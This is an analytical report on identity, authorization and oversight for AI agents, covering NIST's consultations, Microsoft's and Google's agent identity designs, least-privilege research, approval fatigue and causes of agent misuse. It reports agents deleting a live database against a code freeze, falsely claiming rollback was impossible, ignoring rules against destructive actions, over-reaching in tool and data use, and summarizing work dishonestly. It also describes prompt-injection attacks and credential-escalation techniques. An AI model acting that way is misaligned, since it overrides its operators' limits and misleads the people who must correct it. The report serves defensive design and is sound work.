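NIST asked for public comment on agents twice in early 2026. Its January request covered agent security in general and drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, released in February, dealt specifically with identity and authorization. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo.

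*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's own account of the first consultation, found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who work at a technology policy think tank, report that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks. They treat identity as a separate debate, in which a large group of commenters, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, wanted agents to have their own identities, with verifiable credentials, narrow permissions and very fast revocation. Ericsson called agents "new insiders".

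Some respondents to the concept paper went further. Aegis Labs (2026) argued that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from humans and service accounts, and need a new authorization model. SpruceID read the paper as a sign that the government sees agents as "a new class of digital actor". 1Password stressed authentication and authorization that adapt as an agent's behavior changes, a feature that a company could in principle add to any kind of account. These are three of hundreds of respondents, and each has its own technology to promote.

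NIST announced on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that it had released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) NIST also drew on the comments in a post of August 27, 2026, which argued that agents should be "treated like first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, "bound to and by the identity of the user or system operating the agent". NIST added that companies and identity vendors agree on this.

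An agent is first-class in the statement's sense if it has its own identity instead of sharing someone else's. A company could meet that requirement with one well-managed service account per agent, because NIST recommends SPIFFE and OAuth for the purpose, the same standards that supporters of the service model use. The second half of the statement also limits the agent's independence, since its identity must be traceable to its operator. That settles who is responsible when the operator is a person, but if it's a system, such as the timer that starts a job at 3 a.m., someone still has to name a responsible person.

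Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses will become the default other companies must build against. Courts, government buyers and insurers may come to expect it even if it is officially voluntary. Because several commenters are promoting their own designs, this is a reason for NIST to specify what an agent's identity must do and let companies decide how to do it.

### How Microsoft separates credentials from permissions

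Microsoft's Entra Agent ID separates the credentials and permissions that an ordinary account holds together. The blueprint, the template from which an organization creates agents, holds the credentials. Each agent identity has permissions but no credentials of its own.

Suppose Mira's company makes a blueprint for the accounts department and creates three agents from it, for invoices, tax and expenses. When the invoice agent needs supplier records, the blueprint's credential gets it an access token with the invoice agent's permissions but not those of the other two.

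In Microsoft's planning guide, the access token also depends on whether a user is signed in. In the interactive pattern, Mira is signed in, and the token follows the delegate model by naming her as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the agent can reach only her data. In the autonomous pattern, nobody is signed in and the token's subject is the agent, as in the service model. An agent that answers Mira's questions by day and checks invoices at night needs both kinds of token, and its software has to choose the right one for each operation.

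That choice matters because Microsoft describes autonomous access as broad and tenant-wide (a tenant is one organization's part of Entra). The agent's permission to read mail could then cover every employee's mailbox, even though it only needs the one that receives invoices. If a programming mistake makes the agent use its nighttime token to answer Mira's daytime question about salaries, she could get information that delegation was supposed to keep from her.

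Microsoft advises against using service principals, its version of service accounts, for agents because it designed them for "deterministic, static workloads". Service principals don't require a sponsor, and they lack the blueprint's central control over credentials and the blocks on some powerful permissions. The blocks make particular sense for software that chooses its own steps. But a required sponsor would be just as useful for the program that backs up the ledger, so some of these differences are improvements that Microsoft could also make for other software. It advises against regular user accounts mostly because of the failed login checks and misdirected HR processes already described, but also because agents would appear among the employees in the company's address list.

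Booth and colleagues also asked whether agents' identities should be persistent or tied to specific tasks, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Microsoft allows either. A program can create an agent identity when a task starts, with permissions inherited from the blueprint, and delete it when the task ends. But outside platforms that create identities without a signed-in person are limited to 250 per blueprint. Giving each of the 700,000 simultaneous sessions imagined earlier its own identity would therefore require 2,800 blueprints and still exceed the directory's default limit.

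### One stolen credential, three agents

Compass Security spent about two weeks testing Entra Agent ID and published its findings in June 2026. The main weakness it describes is that someone who steals a blueprint's credential can act as any agent created from that blueprint. At Mira's company, the thief would have the combined permissions of the invoice, tax and expense agents, even if the company had limited each one. The credential can also be a client secret, the kind of stored password that the newer service designs try to get rid of.

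Microsoft recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents in which an attacker who compromised one could be expected to compromise the rest. If the three agents run on the same machine and share its files, separate credentials wouldn't help much, because an attacker could steal them all at once. If the expense agent runs elsewhere, it should have its own blueprint.

Instead of breaking into the machine, an attacker can take over the account of a blueprint's owner, who manages its technical side and can add credentials to it. Compass showed that an attacker who had done this could add a credential, act as one of the blueprint's agents and use that agent's permissions to make the owner a Global Administrator, with control of the whole directory. The attack worked because the agent had permission to assign administrator roles. Ordinary service principals have the same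 weakness when a low-level employee owns a powerful one.

Microsoft's blocks on dangerous permissions have gaps too. Compass tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions, and Entra blocked 97 of them but allowed six that Compass considered dangerous. For example, Entra blocked one permission to change other applications but allowed another that also lets an agent add credentials to them. Administrators may also overlook some of an agent's permissions, because those inherited through the blueprint don't appear on the agent's own entry.

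The risk extends across companies when an agent comes from a vendor. The vendor keeps the blueprint and its credential, while the customer's directory holds the agent identities. Anyone with the credential can create more agents in the customer's directory, and these can inherit permissions the customer approved for the blueprint. In the Drift theft, tokens stolen from one vendor gave attackers access to the systems of hundreds of customers. A vendor's blueprint could become a similar target.

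### How Google ties the identity to one agent

Google Cloud gives each agent its own credential. When a company deploys an agent, Google assigns it a SPIFFE name, built from the company's trust domain, the Google service and the path to the resource that hosts the agent. Google also issues the agent a 24-hour certificate and renews it automatically. Administrators grant permissions directly to the agent's name. By default, multiple programs can't share the identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it.

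A day is a fairly long lifetime for a certificate. A thief who copied a certificate and its private key at a random moment could use them for another 12 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for the one-hour certificate in the earlier example. But the theft would expose only one agent, whereas a stolen Microsoft blueprint credential exposes all the agents created from it.

Access tokens for Google Cloud are bound to the certificate, so a copied token fails without the matching key. In the PocketOS case, if the token that Cursor found had been bound to another program's key, the agent couldn't have used it without finding that key too. Binding doesn't help with a colleague's saved password, or with the API keys that many outside services still require. Google lets companies keep such keys in a credential vault called the auth manager, but the outside service will still accept a key from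 anyone who has it.

The auth manager also handles authority that comes from a user separately. If Mira asks the agent to look at her tasks in Jira, a project tracker, the auth manager shows her a consent screen and obtains an OAuth token. The agent uses its own identity to access that token, and Google's logs show both the agent and Mira.

Google lists this route for outside tools such as Jira and GitHub, but for its own cloud services it lists the agent's own identity. If Mira's company kept its salary files in Google's cloud storage and let a shared agent read them, the storage service would presumably check the agent's permissions no matter who had asked. The agent could then be a confused deputy for payroll, even if delegation worked well for the company's project tracker.

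The two designs borrow from the older models as follows:

| Model | Microsoft's design | Google's design |
|---|---|---|
| User | Optional user account with a mailbox and a manager | No user account |
| Service | The agent can get tokens in its own name, with no person present | SPIFFE name, certificate and permissions granted to the agent |
| Delegate | Tokens that name the user as subject and the agent as actor | User's OAuth token, held in the auth manager |
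| Added for agents | Required sponsor, shared blueprint, blocked permissions | A separate identity for each agent, which other accounts can't impersonate |

### A new class or a relabeled service account

Compass found that Microsoft built agent identities on its existing service principals. Microsoft advertises "distinct audit log entries" for agents in its planning guide, but its FAQ, as of June 2026, acknowledged that audit logs don't distinguish agent identities by default. The logs attribute an agent identity's actions to a service principal, and actions through an agent's user account to a user.

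An investigator can still learn whether an entry belongs to an agent by looking up its ID number in the directory or matching it against the login records. But someone scanning the log won't see at a glance which actions were taken by agents, and the lookup may become harder once the company has deleted the agent. The log itself should identify agents, since the separate class of account exists partly to make them visible.

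Software outside the directory may not recognize the class. Agent identities can't use Microsoft's sign-in pages, so they can't log in to web applications through single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many applications. They have to use an application's programming interface instead, and if it has none, the company still has to give the agent a user account.

Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest IETF meeting. Writing afterward in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the identity specialist Flanagan (2026) was unimpressed by claims that the problem is new. Flanagan argues that standards bodies have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and that AI mostly brings back the unsolved parts "at considerably greater speed and scale". Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify agents in the first place.

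The value of a separate class of account for agents depends on what the company wants to do. To shut off one misbehaving agent, the company needs a separate identity for it, which a service account can provide. To find out who asked for a payment, it needs a token that names the user. A new class is useful when the company wants to apply a rule to every agent or require something of whoever creates one, because neither works unless the directory records which accounts belong to agents. Both products are therefore technically close to well-designed service accounts, and their useful addition is the rules that come with them. The clearest example is Microsoft's requirement that agents have a sponsor.

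### What a sponsor adds

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement agent that a team launches in a hurry on an existing service account. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and changed supplier bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, so nobody in particular had to decide whether it should be able to do these things.

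Microsoft splits responsibility for an agent between two people. The owner handles technical work such as configuration. The sponsor answers for the agent's business purpose and decides whether it stays in use, without needing administrator access. At Mira's company, the owner might be a developer and the sponsor the head of accounts. The division is sensible because the developer may not know whether the company still needs the invoice agent, and the head of accounts shouldn't handle its credentials.

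A sponsor is most useful before anything goes wrong. If the invoice agent asks for permission to change bank details, a sponsor who understands the accounts department can say that the agent has no reason to change them. If the agent suddenly reads 4,000 supplier accounts, the security staff know whom to call. Afterward, the sponsor can explain why the agent had a permission, but to find out why the agent used it on a given occasion, auditors need the name of whoever assigned the task and a record of what the agent read.

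In Compass's tests, the only technical control sponsors had over agents was the ability to add more sponsors. The tests covered credentials, permissions and ownership, but not disabling or deleting an agent, which Microsoft's documentation allows sponsors to do. A sponsor who can stop an agent but can't change its permissions has about the right amount of power.

Requiring a sponsor doesn't guarantee that the sponsor knows about the agent. In one of Compass's demonstrations, an attacker creates an agent in another organization's directory and meets the sponsor requirement with just the username of someone who works there. A company that wants accountability should ask the named person to accept the job and to reconfirm every few months. It should also track how many agents each person sponsors, since a manager who sponsors 300 probably isn't supervising any of them.

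### When the agent or its sponsor goes

Deleting an agent stops it but can leave its permissions or user account behind. In Google's system, permissions granted to the agent's name stay in the access rules as inactive entries until an administrator removes them. In Microsoft's, an agent's user account stays in the directory after someone deletes the agent identity or its blueprint. The account can't log in, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled, so an auditor counting active accounts may include it.

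These leftovers would be dangerous if a new agent could inherit them. Google prevents this by taking the agent's identifier from the resource that hosts it. If Mira's company deletes its invoice agent and deploys an exact copy under the same display name, the copy gets a new identifier and has none of the old permissions until an administrator grants them again.

That rule is safe when an agent is replaced, but an agent that stays on the same resource would presumably keep its identifier and permissions even after a developer gave it a payment tool, so the company still has to review such changes separately.

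A sponsor's departure is harder to notice because nothing stops working. If Mira leaves, any agent that depends on her authority should lose its access when the company closes her account. An agent with its own identity gets its tokens through the blueprint, without involving the sponsor, so it can presumably keep drafting payments after its sponsor, the head of accounts, has left. Microsoft's guides to planning and core concepts require a sponsor at the start but don't explain what happens when one leaves.

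The company could pass the agent to the sponsor's manager automatically, which keeps the sponsor field filled but may make someone responsible who has never heard of the agent. It would be safer to give the manager a deadline, say two weeks, and suspend the agent if nobody has accepted it by then. Some invoices would be late, but the company would learn from the complaints who depends on the agent and might make a good sponsor.

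## Whether an agent's permissions can be set in advance

The head of accounts, who sponsors Mira's agent, must set its permissions before it has seen any invoices. Suppose she lets it read the 40 invoices, look up the 40 suppliers and draft payments. Invoice 23 then charges $90 an hour for work listed in the ledger at $80. The signed contract would show which rate is right, but the agent can't read it because nobody thought to give it access to that folder.

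A service account would cover the contract only if the company had known at deployment that the agent would need it. A user account would probably cover it, because companies give employees broad access and rely on them to judge when to use it. Under the delegate model, access depends on what Mira consented to at the start, when she hadn't read invoice 23 either. Booth and colleagues raise this problem when they ask about least privilege for agents whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

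In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, because agents come up with actions that nobody listed and a token's contents are fixed when it is issued. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) is more optimistic because an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict the necessary permissions before work starts, which was never practical for employees.

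### Ways to narrow an agent's access

Setting permissions in advance usually starts with a role. An "accounts clerk" role would let the agent open the contract it needs, and also the contracts of Mira's 3,999 other suppliers. Unneeded permissions like these are normal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

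Attribute-based rules also consider the circumstances of a request. The company could let the agent read a contract only if its supplier has an invoice in the current batch, which would keep thousands of other contracts closed. But the system needs a trustworthy source of information about those circumstances. Surapani and colleagues warn against rules that rely on facts supplied by the model they are meant to control. If the agent can open any file by stating that the file is relevant to an invoice, the rule barely restricts access.

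Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a published extension to OAuth, replace a broad scope such as `payments.draft` with a structured description of the operation. For one invoice, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_draft",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "supplier": "S-1047",
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "max_amount": "3200.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

With these details in the token, the payment system could refuse a $4,800 draft for this $3,200 invoice, which the broad scope would have allowed. The maximum should come from a purchase order or another record that the supplier can't edit. Surapani and colleagues add that both sides need a shared vocabulary for these descriptions. They also say that no standard translates an instruction like Mira's into such a description.

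An agent can also start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, now includes a step-up process in which the agent's software can request a broader scope after a tool refuses a call because the token's scope is too narrow. Permissions can also end early. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is finished. With PORTICO, Mira's agent could read the contract for invoice 23 and lose access to it before starting invoice 24.

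Ibrahim and Li would define the boundary by resources instead of operations, and check it each time the agent acts. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. At Mira's company, the boundary could be "read anything that belongs to these 40 suppliers", which covers the contract even though nobody foresaw the need for it.

A wide boundary works well for reading, where needs are hardest to predict. The agent might need to read a contract, a delivery note or an old email, but it needs to create only a draft payment. The company can therefore list in advance what the agent may change, and set a wider boundary around what it may read.

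### A refused call, step by step

All these rules need something to enforce them. A policy enforcement point is a checker outside the model that examines each tool call before it runs, much as Anderson's reference monitor examines each access. Surapani and colleagues trace an example through one:

1. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. The system gives it permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
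2. The assistant requests the calendar entries, and the checker allows the call.
3. The entries arrive, and the system labels their text as untrusted. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address.
4. The model proposes looking up the salary in the HR system. The checker refuses because the task doesn't include HR records and the idea came from untrusted text.
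5. The model proposes an email to the outside address. The checker refuses again, because the task doesn't include sending anything.
6. The checker records both decisions. The user can then confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow it.

The checker doesn't have to recognize the invitation as an attack, which is a big advantage over trying to filter out malicious text. But the same two reasons could also lead it to deny Mira's agent access to the contract. The contract wasn't part of the task, and the agent requested it because of a figure in an invoice, which is also untrusted text. The checker can tell the two cases apart only if someone has given it a rule that separates them, such as the boundary around the 40 suppliers. Checking every call lets the company use more information in each decision, but someone still has to write the policy beforehand.

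The checker's position also matters. A checker next to the model has access to the task and the source of a request, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. A checker at the email service is much harder to bypass, but it may have only a valid token and an outside recipient to evaluate. In that case, it has to either block all outside email or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

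### What tight and loose limits cost

Noyan's experiment measures the trade-off most clearly. It uses 600 written tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict those permissions, then tested it on the other 100.

Role limits alone cut exposure by 28% compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, when riskier permissions count for more. Adding the per-task predictions raised the reduction to 84%. But the predictions removed at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks. At 500 such tasks a day, about 105 would fail or wait for someone to grant more access.

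Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission from only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one to 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Before the tests, Noyan had set a standard for deployment that included withholding necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks. No version met the whole standard. At least on these invented tasks, permissions predicted from a task description are therefore good at reducing exposure but not yet reliable enough to determine access on their own.

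Loose limits matter more because some agents use more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 scenarios, each offering three modest tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

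Yang and colleagues also made the less powerful tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 cases, after trying one less powerful tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that usually respects least privilege may therefore stop doing so when the network is unreliable. Telling agents how powerful each tool is helps more when the prompt also tells them to prefer the least powerful one, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

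Agents also read more than they need. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in eight areas involving private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorized. The best predictor of the excess was how specific the request was, so Mira might reduce it by asking the agent to "match these 40 invoices to the ledger" rather than "sort these out".

These results favor enforcing limits over trusting the model to restrain itself, though newer models may do better. But enforced limits need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

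### When permitted steps add up to something forbidden

Suppose a budget consultant may see what Mira's company spends in total but not what any one supplier charges, because he also works for some of the suppliers' competitors. On Monday, the agent sends him the total for all 40 invoices, $128,000. On Tuesday, one supplier withdraws its invoice, and the agent sends the corrected total for the other 39, $124,800. Each message contains only a total, which he is allowed to see. But if he knows which supplier withdrew, he can subtract one total from the other and learn that it charged $3,200.

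Security specialists call this the aggregation problem, and it can involve actions as well as information. If Mira can approve payments of up to $5,000 and larger ones need a manager, the agent could split a $12,000 invoice into three drafts of $4,000. Mira could then approve each draft, even though she isn't authorized to approve the full amount.

Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether the user may see it. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits the combined use of information to what the task allows. Narrower permissions don't solve the problem, because each step in these examples needs only a permission the agent should have.

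One crude solution is to ban risky combinations of permissions. Noyan tested rules such as "no web requests for an agent that can read the database", with exceptions for departments whose work requires both. When the company used role limits and these bans without per-task predictions, the bans blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the department's role included both. Blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first should allow most of these tasks, though Noyan hasn't tested this.

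Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, instead track where information comes from. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and try to email it. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but their monitor has recorded that the file came from the individual rows, so it can compare the attachment with the user's instruction and block the email.

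They tested the monitor on two small models in simulated office tasks. Without it, one model carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 attacks and the other in 58. With it, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each model also completed four fewer tasks out of 120 when monitored. When the monitor received incomplete records and blocked whatever it couldn't verify, only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded, so a company needs good records from all its tools.

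The monitor depends on the user stating the restriction, and it would probably miss the consultant's subtraction because both messages are totals. To prevent that, the company would have to track what each recipient already knows. Stopping the split payment is much easier, since the payment system can add up the drafts for an invoice before it applies Mira's limit.

### What people approve

If neither a rule nor a monitor can decide, the agent can ask a person. NIST warns that relying on this too heavily causes consent fatigue. It compares this fatigue to attacks that send someone repeated login requests until they approve one to stop the requests. Once people click "allow" by habit, their approval is poor evidence that they authorized the action.

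Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

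Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the reviewer, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline over a session is what you would expect from fatigue, and a clerk who handles 40 invoices could easily see 50 prompts in a morning.

Many users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

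Better prompts help with the second problem. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a plain prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log approved 33%, and those who saw a statement of the combined consequence approved 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. More information also took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement and 16 with the plain prompt. At those speeds, Mira would need about 22 minutes to review 40 payments with the consequence statement and 11 with the plain prompt.

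One alternative is to let people set rules once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with other methods among 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

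The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved every action individually. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly put off the decision. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan's data don't explain this difference, but setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random.

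The share of bad requests that people approved one at a time varies widely between these studies:

| Study | Bad requests shown to each person | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a long session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |

The studies used different tasks, and some of Yan's bad requests were fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight. But the worst result comes from the study in which bad requests were rarest. Bad requests are also rare in ordinary work, so the other two studies may overstate how well human review would work at Mira's company.

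### Approving a plan or each action

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more threats by reviewing them, because people may reject a plan when they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue.

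Mira's plan could say that the agent will read records belonging to 40 suppliers and draft one payment per invoice, totaling no more than $130,000. She can judge that in a minute, and the total would be hard to see if she approved 40 drafts separately. But she approves the plan before the agent has opened the invoices, so she can't know about a wrong amount or a changed bank account. A plan also limits the agent only if a checker enforces it, because an agent that promises to follow a plan can still depart from it.

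If Mira approves each action instead, she sees the actual amount and recipient, but by the thirtieth request she may not be reading them. It makes sense to save her attention for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that works roughly like this. Its agents can read logs and change files in the user's own project without asking, but they need approval for changes elsewhere. They also need approval every time they submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations.

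Checks partway through a job can also save time. In a 48-person experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. In the formative study that preceded the experiment, people were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end. It would be sensible for Mira to approve the plan, let a checker enforce it, and answer questions only about exceptions such as invoice 23. She would then approve the finished payments in a list that highlights new bank accounts and amounts that don't match the ledger.

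### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A company could answer part of the question by recording which permissions each run of a job needs. Suppose the invoice agent needs 12 permissions over its first 500 runs, and the next 500 add none. The company could then set that job's permissions in advance, as the service model assumes. If every hundred runs legitimately need a few new permissions, the company will have to decide on some permissions while the agent is working. The record has to separate what the agent needed from what it used, because agents often use more than they need.

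Comparing the methods fairly would take a larger trial in which companies randomly assigned real tasks to role-wide access, permissions predicted for each task, or an approved plan with a check on every call. They would count the tasks that stalled, the unauthorized actions that succeeded and the time people spent on approvals. The trial would need to keep bad requests rare and use reviewers who do the job every day.

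Anthropic's data from real use are the closest evidence so far. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If random assignment produced the same gap, that would be strong evidence against asking a person about every action. If permissions predicted in advance also stalled fewer than, say, 1% of real tasks, there would be little reason to give agents the broad access that employees have.

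## Why agents misuse access they were properly given

However Mira's company sets her agent's permissions, they will allow some harmful actions. Suppose the agent drafts a $3,200 payment to the wrong bank account, Mira doesn't notice, and the money goes out. The payment log could look the same in all of these cases:

- The agent misread a digit on a blurry scan.
- Hidden text in the invoice told the agent to use a fraudster's account.
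- The agent's instructions once told it to support local suppliers. The company has dropped that policy, but the agent still pursues it and sends the money to a local firm.

When an agent misuses its access, it has made a mistake, been hijacked by an outsider, or pursued an aim that the company doesn't share. The risk of mistakes is a reason to use the service model, because narrow, fixed permissions prevent the worst accidents. The risk of hijacking is a reason to use the delegate model, because a token limited to one person and one task restricts what an outsider can do. The risk that an agent has aims of its own is a reason to use the insider model, which allows for an actor that hides what it does. A company therefore needs some idea of how common each cause is, and the evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

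### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but he recovered it himself.

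When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its queries returned no results. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence, but nothing in the story suggests that an outsider was involved or that the deletion would have served any goal. The agent had permission to delete the database, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is an access control fix, and it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

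The false report about the rollback could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. Newer models seem to describe their work more honestly. In an Anthropic test, Claude Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to an agency's review of Anthropic's test report (Digital Applied, 2026).

In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, which Auth0 used to argue for a separate class of account, the agent also ignored a written rule against destructive actions. But Replit's fix wouldn't have been enough, because the token the agent found already gave access to the live system. If PocketOS had kept its backups behind a different credential, it would still have lost the database but could have restored it.

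Mistakes are probably the most common cause of misuse, since they can happen without an attacker or an unusual goal. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they happen, though. The study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files counts incidents but not the tasks that went well, and companies have little reason to publicize mistakes they caught quickly, such as a duplicate payment.

### How often hidden instructions work

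An outsider who wants to hijack Mira's agent doesn't need an account at her company. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes attackers who can't talk to the agent directly as highly realistic, though the most constrained of the kinds it considers. People have already used prompt injection to get into private code repositories on GitHub.

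Success rates for prompt injection attacks have fallen quickly in tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a benchmark of 19 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview. If those rates held in practice, a fraudster who sent one poisoned invoice to each of 1,000 companies would succeed about 180 times against Opus 4.6 and once against Mythos Preview.

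A fraudster can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%. The measured success rate for Mythos Preview after 100 attempts was still near zero, which suggests that repeating a failed attack doesn't help much.

Attackers may succeed more often if they rewrite the attack in response to what the model does. Digital Applied reports that in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, such attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, got the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version, reports a further improvement against instructions hidden in what the model reads.

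These figures are all for Anthropic's models. A company that runs an older or cheaper model may still be closer to 18% than to 0.1%. The figures also measure how vulnerable a model is, not how often anyone attacks it, and nobody knows what share of real invoices contain hidden instructions. If more people gave agents access to money, attacks would become more worthwhile, which could partly offset a fall in the success rate.

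A low score also doesn't cover attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. Kim and colleagues list these separately, giving false values for sensitive financial parameters as an example. If a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice and changes the bank account, the agent can ignore every hidden instruction and still draft a payment to the fraudster. Mira might fall for the same invoice. Checking the bank account against the supplier's record would stop the payment in either case.

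### The victim's own AI tool

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest known theft to involve a company's own AI tool. Binance's account of the theft includes both a fake job interview and an internal AI tool (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*).

According to the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers compromised the computers of two software engineers, one through the interview and the other through software hidden in an advertisement. On October 20, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. They later drained the money through another engineer's computer.

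Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were familiar, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal said none of them needed a model. Segal called the attack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

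Segal's point usefully corrects the focus on hackers' own AI, but it also limits what the case shows about agents. Using the tool was one step in a months-long operation that depended on ordinary weaknesses. If Binance had narrowed the deployment permission, the hackers might have controlled the same computers and AI tool without being able to move the money.

The attack also seems to differ from hiding text in an invoice. The hackers had already broken into engineers' computers, and an internal tool normally takes instructions from whoever is logged in. A model that ignored all instructions in documents could still obey a request that came through the proper channel and appeared to be from an authorized engineer, because it can't see who is at the keyboard. Even quite recent models have this weakness. The review of Mythos 5.1 singles out its willingness to accept claims of authorization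 that it can't verify.

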